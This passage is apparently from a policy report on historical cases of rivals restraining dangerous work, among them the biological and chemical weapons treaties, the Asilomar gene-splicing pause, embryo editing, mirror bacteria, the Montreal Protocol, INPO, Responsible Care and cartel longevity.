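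Inspectors would have been less certain to find Biopreparat than Wasil and colleagues suggest. An organisation with 50,000 employees is hard to hide from people who can walk into its buildings, and inspectors could at least have asked why a vaccine plant needed so much capacity, but a smaller programme would be harder to catch. Governments negotiated a system of checks in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001. An American ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The American government also worried about exposing companies' trade secrets, a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

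Members still rely mainly on the annual reports they have exchanged since 1987 about their own laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The convention's permanent support office has three full-time staff.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Its definition of a weapon addresses the problem that negotiators in the 1920s could not solve. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. The definition also covers toxic chemicals not yet invented.

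The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty and has 193 members. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, watch countries destroy their stocks and investigate reports of attacks. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notification. The accused country has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-country Executive Council can stop the inspection. In the treaty's first 25 years no member asked for a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

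Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a good record of destroying their declared stockpiles. They declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that all of them were destroyed. Russia, which had the most, finished in September 2017. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could verify only what governments declared or what the inspectors found. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes, but it kept using chemical weapons. Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare* puts the death toll from an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 at 70 or more. Syria and Russia denied responsibility, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine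 there. By then the OPCW had suspended Syria's voting rights. It could not impose sanctions, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council.

Russia is the more serious case, because the treaty's main purpose was to remove the Russian and American arsenals. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. If Britain is right, Russia kept or made at least a small amount of nerve agent while inspectors were certifying the destruction of its declared stock. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops were using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW at first called the accusations "insufficiently substantiated". Later that year it found a riot-control gas, which the convention bans as a method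 of warfare, in samples from the front, but it did not say who had used it.

### What the signatories gave up

These agreements count as four episodes, with the failed Washington ban of 1922 as part of the effort that led to Geneva.

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Yes, except the United States | No, there was no race in gas weapons yet | No, it failed in the first general war |
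| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Partly, the United States and Japan stayed out | No, development continued | Partly, Italy broke it within eight years but the powers fighting in Europe kept it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No, the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes, though the race was over | Yes for the large stockpiles, despite later violations |

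The Hague declaration nominally lasted 15 years, but the European powers were at peace for most of that time and had no reason to use gas. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, but it does not count as successful joint control because the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the four with a good claim to success, and it required little of the two largest owners beyond what they had already agreed to do. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Much of the American stock was old, and Congress had ordered its destruction in 1985. Their situation was close to what Oye calls Harmony, although each country still had an interest in the destruction of the other's weapons.

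The United States gave up even less under the biological convention, since Nixon had already closed the American programme. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a weapon it wanted, and it signed knowing that nobody could check whether it did.

Governments that still wanted chemical weapons had more reason to stay out of the 1993 treaty, because joining meant admitting inspectors. Egypt and North Korea did not sign, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Syria stayed out for 20 years and joined only after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes.

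## Gene splicing and edited babies: restraint among competing scientists

Competing scientists have also tried together to limit dangerous work, though they race for discoveries, patents and profits rather than military strength. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. No law required anyone to comply, yet the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, ended it seven months later. Scientists have since tried to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies and, from 2024, the creation of mirror-image bacteria.

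### One laboratory stops and its rivals continue

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, lets researchers put a gene from one organism into another, often a bacterium that copies the gene as it multiplies. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene and urged Berg to stop. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg postponed similar work.

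Berg's caution slowed his own laboratory but not its competitors. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), spliced genes for antibiotic resistance and copied them in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then helped them do the same with frog DNA, which he chose partly because it raised fewer safety worries. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had worked. He was upset because his group had lost the credit for being first to clone genes.

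### What the biologists suspended

In the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. The biologists admitted that they were worried about a potential risk and had little experimental evidence that it was real.

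The signers asked for a pause that covered their own research, since Berg worked on tumour viruses and Cohen on antibiotic resistance. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, although the frog experiment had made work with it the most exciting part of the field. In May 1974 the New York Times had reported that bacteria carrying animal or human genes might one day make insulin for diabetics. Boyer was already thinking about producing hormones this way. The pause allowed that work, so it did little to hold back the future biotechnology industry.

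Almost any good molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, because the technique was simple. Many scientists protested against the letter, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no breach is known. A scientist had little to gain from a secret experiment, however, because getting credit for a discovery meant publishing it, which would have exposed the breach.

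Biologists also had a selfish reason to be careful. If a dangerous microbe escaped, the people in the laboratory would probably catch it first, and Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. This made their situation closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since many would have been content to wait as long as their competitors did.

Competition for patents continued during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied to patent the basic methods of gene splicing, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Filing did not break any promise, and the legal deadline was close. But Morrow and another co-author objected to being left out, and Berg worried that news of the patent would derail the safety talks. Cohen later argued that the patent would improve safety, because Stanford could require companies that licensed the methods to follow government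 guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled how the technology was used.

### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that should still wait:

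| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, weakened host bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria |
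| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, rigorously tested host bacteria | Making the more dangerous human pathogens resistant to useful drugs |
| Too high for existing precautions | Experiment deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes |

The most useful idea at the conference was to weaken the bacteria so they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could then resume experiments by using these safer bacteria, which gave laboratories a reason to develop them.

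In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A spilled flask of 10 billion bacteria might still release about 100 survivors, so the NIH also required physical barriers. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals.

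Congress considered laws on gene splicing but passed none. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. It could not enforce them this way against companies that used private funds.

### The race for insulin

The competition to clone the insulin gene soon put pressure on the guidelines. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, copied the rat gene using a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. He had apparently misunderstood its status. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but went on studying the clones for weeks before destroying them. The team then published the result, saying they had used a different plasmid, but the NIH had certified that one only three weeks before they finished, which led to suspicion that they had not done the experiment as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory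 at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Boyer found a legal way around the strictest rules. In 1976 he had co-founded Genentech to make medicines by gene splicing. Copying natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Walter Gilbert's competing group at Harvard took its experiments to a P4 laboratory in Britain. Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin in September 1978. This was better than simple evasion because the company had avoided the feared hazard of unknown animal or viral DNA, but the rules had also influenced who won.

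The NIH began relaxing the guidelines late in 1978. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to experience showing that the dangers were minimal. One discovery also suggested that bacteria could not readily use most natural genes from higher organisms, because those genes contain extra stretches that bacteria cannot remove. Yi puts more weight on commercial and political pressure for deregulation. Both accounts are plausible but hard to separate, because the evidence favoured what companies and most researchers already wanted. Restraint would have faced a harder test if the new evidence had shown greater danger.

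### Who decided what counted as a risk

Critics have long complained that scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of genetically engineering people and of military uses of gene splicing. The organisers had approached Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but did not invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. People outside science who might bear the risks had little say, and the scientists who assessed the hazards wanted to get back to work.

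Berg's defence was that early caution helped gene splicing succeed by calming public fears and giving laboratories common rules. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible in less than four days. Biologists could decide which microbes needed an airlock, but they had no comparable way to settle an argument about eugenics. This is a good defence of the safety rules, but it does not explain why scientists should decide the other questions, or why they could not hold a second meeting with more people.

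Leaving out military uses looked more reasonable then than it does now. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only a month later, so governments seemed to have dealt with the subject. But the Soviet Union was already expanding its secret germ-weapons programme.

### The births in China

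The other excluded subject came up again 40 years later. By then scientists could change DNA with CRISPR, a tool that cuts it at a chosen place. Editing an embryo can alter every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so the change may pass to later generations.

In December 2015 Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington on human gene editing. Its organisers declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. They did not object to laboratory research. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the process with that of the 1970s, because in both cases private discussions led to a published appeal and then a conference.

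The restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

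He Jiankui revealed his experiment by announcing it, just as a scientist who broke the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing would have been exposed by publishing the results. A clinic that secretly sold edited embryos to wealthy parents would have no need to publicize its work.

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit said the risks were still too great for clinical trials but that it was time to plan a route towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that other scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, wanted firmer restraint and called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, again found that the safety evidence was inadequate.

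### Laws and companies in 2025 and 2026

China changed its criminal law in 2021 to punish people who implant edited embryos, and Britain also forbids implanting them. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes a disagreement among legal scholars in South Africa about what the law there allows. In the United States, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills since 2015 that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This makes it impossible to start a pregnancy legally with an edited embryo, but the restriction is weaker than it looks because Congress has to renew the clause every year. Privately funded laboratory work also remains legal, according to a 2025 report carried by Jewish World Review.

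Several companies now hope the restriction will be lifted. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, which NPR (2025) called the first company to announce plans to create gene-edited babies. It closed within months. Bootstrap Bio, which had considered trials in Honduras, also closed, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

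Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes the remaining ventures. Preventive, whose investors include the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, promises to operate only in the United States and follow its laws. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reported that the company was testing its methods on cells by September 2026. Earlier that year, another team edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reported other researchers' alarm.

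There are still good technical reasons to wait. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely remove only a few for testing, so they may approve an embryo with harmful changes in the cells they didn't test. One biologist told an audience in 2025 that a well-funded team could probably produce a pregnancy abroad in 12 to 24 months. But three professional societies estimated in May 2025 that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade".

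Until recently, scientists also had little to gain by going first. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involved couples who could not use this method. The market would be much larger if parents could buy greater intelligence or height, but many genes affect such traits and experts doubt that editing would work well. If editing these traits becomes practical, or if one country invites embryo-editing companies in, the pressure to race could rise quickly.

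Private patent licensing gives the restraint some support. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in people. This resembles Stanford's argument for its own patent in the 1970s. However, universities and government agencies can use the Broad Institute's tools for internal research without a written licence.

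### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned of this danger in *Science* and advised against trying to create such an organism.

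The warning has wide support but so far has not led to a binding international ban. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world have taken up the issue, and Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) describes a campaign to ban or heavily restrict the research. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules may make useful medicines. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) finds that preventing mirror life is harder than the near-unanimous opposition to it would suggest.

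There is hardly any race to build mirror organisms. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years. They would give up little by stopping now, as governments did when they renounced gas shells in 1899. Unlike gas shells, a mirror bacterium could endanger its makers as much as anyone else, so scientists may still want to stop once they know how to build one.

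### Did the limits hold?

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, from 1974 | Yes, informally and then through NIH guidelines | Partly, the pause left out most animal genes but the guidelines restricted them | Partly, the pause lasted seven months and the guidelines loosened from 1978 |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Partly, through summit statements and separate national laws | Yes for pregnancies, no for laboratory research | Partly, one scientist broke the limit within three years but most have kept it |
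| Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | Partly, many scientists agree but there is no binding ban | Yes, if scientists follow the advice | Too early to say |

Gene splicing is hard to score because the scientists always meant the pause to be short and the guidelines to change. They achieved what they set out to do, but they did not show that rivals could keep a strict limit for ten years while that limit remained a burden.

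The race pressure was also lower than in the military cases. Molecular biologists knew of each other's work and saw the field change within months, but a scientist who came second lost only credit or money. The insulin race came closest to acute pressure, and in that race one laboratory broke the guidelines and another designed its experiments to avoid them.

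## Competing firms: ozone-depleting chemicals, plant safety and cartels

A company that stops selling a profitable but dangerous product usually loses its customers to competitors that carry on. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, spared makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) this problem because it bound their competitors too. Nuclear operators and chemical makers instead tried to regulate their own safety. Rival firms also make secret agreements to raise prices, and economists have measured how long hundreds of these lasted.

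### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, sold them as Freon. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued.

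DuPont opposed further limits until the mid-1980s. In a position statement, the company explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual and research to settle the question fairly soon, so it thought it could wait. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* says the company suspended its search for alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure. CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007) gives both versions without choosing between them. If DuPont did suspend the search for that reason, the critics have the better case, because a company that was only waiting for the science would have wanted substitutes ready in case research confirmed the ozone loss.

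In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The next year DuPont publicly backed a worldwide limit on CFCs. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether. A case study from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits this decision with speeding up the industry's move away from CFCs. Governments then tightened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

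### Why DuPont changed its position

The expected cost of American regulation was probably the main reason DuPont supported a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company pursued its economic interests under pressure from the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. A purely American limit would have hurt DuPont while foreign competitors such as Britain's ICI kept selling, whereas a treaty would restrict those competitors too. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that it saw no crisis that called for "unilateral regulation".

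Substitutes made such a treaty attractive. They cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal and plentiful. Suppose a refrigerator maker can buy CFCs for $1 a kilogram or a substitute for $3 (invented prices). A chemical company that builds a plant to make the substitute will sell almost nothing if its rivals keep selling CFCs, but it will have plenty of customers if every producer has to give them up. DuPont therefore faced a stag hunt, in which it could do well if all producers switched together and badly if it switched alone. A small producer with no substitute to sell had much less to gain.

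DuPont also stood to profit from limits in the short term. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont executives realised that restricting supply would raise the price of CFCs. The substitutes eventually earned more than Freon had. DuPont may not have foreseen this in 1986, but Maxwell and Briscoe note that CFCs were already becoming less profitable and that promising alternatives existed. Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of DuPont's CFC strategy from 1975 to 1995, found that the company put its shareholders first.

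Scientific evidence probably mattered most in 1988. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely less than two weeks after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Profits alone do not explain that timing well, because the company could have made money from a slower phase-out.

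Trade penalties helped bring in other countries. The Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later many products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose export customers, and a producer could not escape the limits by moving there and selling back to members. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

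Monitoring stations can detect large-scale cheating without factory inspections because CFCs stay in the air for decades. After 2012, emissions of one type, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again by 2019 after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

The treaty also started a new race among producers to capture the market for substitutes, as *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes. One group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, did not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warmed the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too, and DuPont again supported limits on a product it sold.

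### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. Two months after that advice, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each company had reason to worry about safety at its least careful competitor, because another serious accident might turn the public against all of them. The scholar Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

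The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the system worked around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected every site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they inspected.

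Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Poor grades also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer could read them and charged badly run plants higher premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had tried. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that could close a plant, backed up both INPO and the insurer.

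These pressures combined at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators who slept on duty. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and INPO's warnings helped prompt the NRC to order a shutdown. An INPO panel of industry experts then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant. Several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

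The industry's record improved greatly. Emergency shutdowns became rarer, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that the collective rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator belonged, so there was no comparison group, and because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

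INPO keeps its grades secret, which encourages plant staff to speak freely but prevents outsiders from checking its judgements. James Ellis, then its chief executive, listed confidentiality among its sources of accountability, along with industry pressure and insurance rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. It reported that NRC managers once accepted all 25,000 of the industry's opinions on new technical specifications over their own staff's objections. If POGO was right, the threat of NRC action behind INPO was weaker than it looked, although Peach Bottom's owner had good reason to take it seriously.

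The nuclear operators also had little to lose by helping one another, because government regulation limited competition between them and they used a small number of known reactor designs. Oil companies compete more directly and keep changing their technology, so they face a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator told the spill commission that an oil-industry version of INPO might fail because companies would not want inspectors to see proprietary information.

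### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

Chemical companies faced a similar crisis after December 1984, when a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public distrusts. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in October 1989 and required every member to follow it.

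Responsible Care set out more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A code might require a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, without saying by how much. It also relied much less on outside checks than INPO did:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Visiting inspectors, many from other operators | Each company assessed itself |
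| What they checked | How well each plant ran | Progress in adopting the required practices |
| Pressure on poor performers | Grades shown to other chief executives, insurance premiums, possible closure by the NRC | Informal pressure and offers of help |
| Strongest penalty that either had helped bring about | A plant shutdown and the removal of executives | None; the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code |

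King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members of the programme reduced their pollution faster than other companies. It used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants report their emissions every year. The sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals are far more harmful than others, so King and Lenox divided each plant's emissions of a chemical by the amount that would legally count as a reportable spill. Ten pounds of a very toxic chemical with a one-pound threshold would count as 10, while 10,000 pounds of a milder one with a 5,000-pound threshold would count as 2. They added up the results for 246 chemicals and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry that year. A company's score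 was the average for its plants, with more weight on the larger ones.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of similar size in the same line of business. The estimates below show how much faster members' scores improved each year than non-members' scores. Negative numbers mean members improved more slowly.

| | Companies | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members compared with similar non-members | −0.045 | −0.021 |
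| Each company or plant compared with itself over time | −0.070, not statistically significant | −0.009, not statistically significant |

The first company estimate is modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. In a separate comparison of total emissions, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

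The study shows that members had no visible advantage in reducing toxic emissions, the subject of much of the public's concern. But the results don't prove that joining made companies worse. The second row of the table controls for permanent differences between companies, but it depends on the few that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered.

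King and Lenox suggested that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones when all had signed the same code. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, and suggested that well-informed outsiders should administer the penalties. The American association later made outside certification compulsory.

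### How FINRA gets its power

A chemical company could avoid Responsible Care by leaving its trade association, but US federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm cannot do business with the public, so even a large broker has to take the rules seriously. A planned AI standards body modeled on FINRA has drawn antitrust objections.

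FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms FINRA punishes. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form regulatory associations under SEC supervision, and Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Courts also limit FINRA's power. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision.

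The SEC had much less success with a voluntary system. In 2004 it began letting the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and four years later the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Compulsory membership does not guarantee good inspections either. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran one of the largest frauds in history.

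FINRA does not count as an episode here, because Congress required brokers to join and they were not racing to develop a dangerous technology.

### Did the firms' limits last?

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, through a treaty that the main producers came to support | Partly, it ended CFCs but the race moved to substitutes | Yes, still in force, despite some illegal production |
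| INPO, 1979 | Yes, every American operator joined | Yes for operating reactors, though there was no race to speak of | Yes, still running |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 in the United States | Yes, among members of the trade association | No, it set no limits on emissions | Yes as a programme, but members cut emissions no faster than other firms |

None of the three cases involved acute race pressure. CFCs were an old product with falling profits, and nuclear operators could improve safety without giving up a technical lead. The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case, because it made companies abandon a product that many customers still wanted.

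### How long cartels last

Cartels are agreements in which rival firms limit output, divide up markets or fix prices. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, so members face the same temptation to cheat as two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Cartels are common. The US Department of Justice alone prosecuted more than 500 between 1961 and 2013 (Levenstein and Suslow 2015, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*).

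*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), an earlier paper, is the most useful single study. It covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven years, a standard deviation of 5.8 and a range of one to 29. About 30% lasted less than five years and 23% more than ten, so roughly a quarter succeeded by the ten-year test.

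Other samples give different averages, as the 2010 study and a survey of the field, Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, show:

| Sample | Number of cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–39 | 71 | 8.3 |
| American export cartels, 1918–65 | 125 | 5.3 (median) |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–72 | 40 | 10 |
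| International, prosecuted in the 1990s | 42 | About 5 |
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |

The Japanese cartels were legal and had their government's support, which may explain why they lasted longest. Some accounts give an average duration of only 3.7 years for 1920–39. That figure is probably too low, because it covers only the 28 cartels that ended before the Second World War began and leaves out those still operating then.

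Investigations ended 49 of the 81 cartels. Most of these were by antitrust authorities acting on tips or on evidence from other cases. Another 17 cartels ended when a member confessed in return for amnesty, seven because outside producers grew too strong, and six mainly because of cheating. The cause of the other two is unknown. These categories can be misleading, since a firm may confess because its cartel has already stopped working. The French company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about a failing cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, after a large competitor refused to join. It did not report another cartel in which two firms still controlled the whole market.

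Secret cheating seems to end fewer cartels than economists once expected. In the 2006 survey's detailed histories of 19 industries, cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels, while new competitors ended just over a third and disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. In some broader samples, "cheating and disagreement" is the recorded cause of between a quarter and more than half of collapses, but that category combines secret violations with open quarrels.

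Members can plan for small violations. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less. About a third of the 81 cartels had some such scheme. At any given age, these cartels were about one-seventh as likely as the others to break up for reasons other than an outside investigation. Cartels that retaliated against cheats were about four times as likely to break up for such reasons. Retaliation may not have caused the collapse, since members probably punish one another most when a cartel is already in trouble. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on tit-for-tat alone. The risk of collapse also more than tripled when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments.

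Cartels differ from safety agreements in two ways that limit the comparison. First, cartels raise their members' profits. Reported price increases for recent international cartels range from 10% to 100%, whereas a safety limit usually costs money, at least initially. Firms therefore have less reason to keep a safety agreement, and one without outside enforcement might well collapse sooner than a cartel. The second difference favors safety agreements, because governments try to break up cartels but can help enforce safety limits, as the NRC did for INPO.

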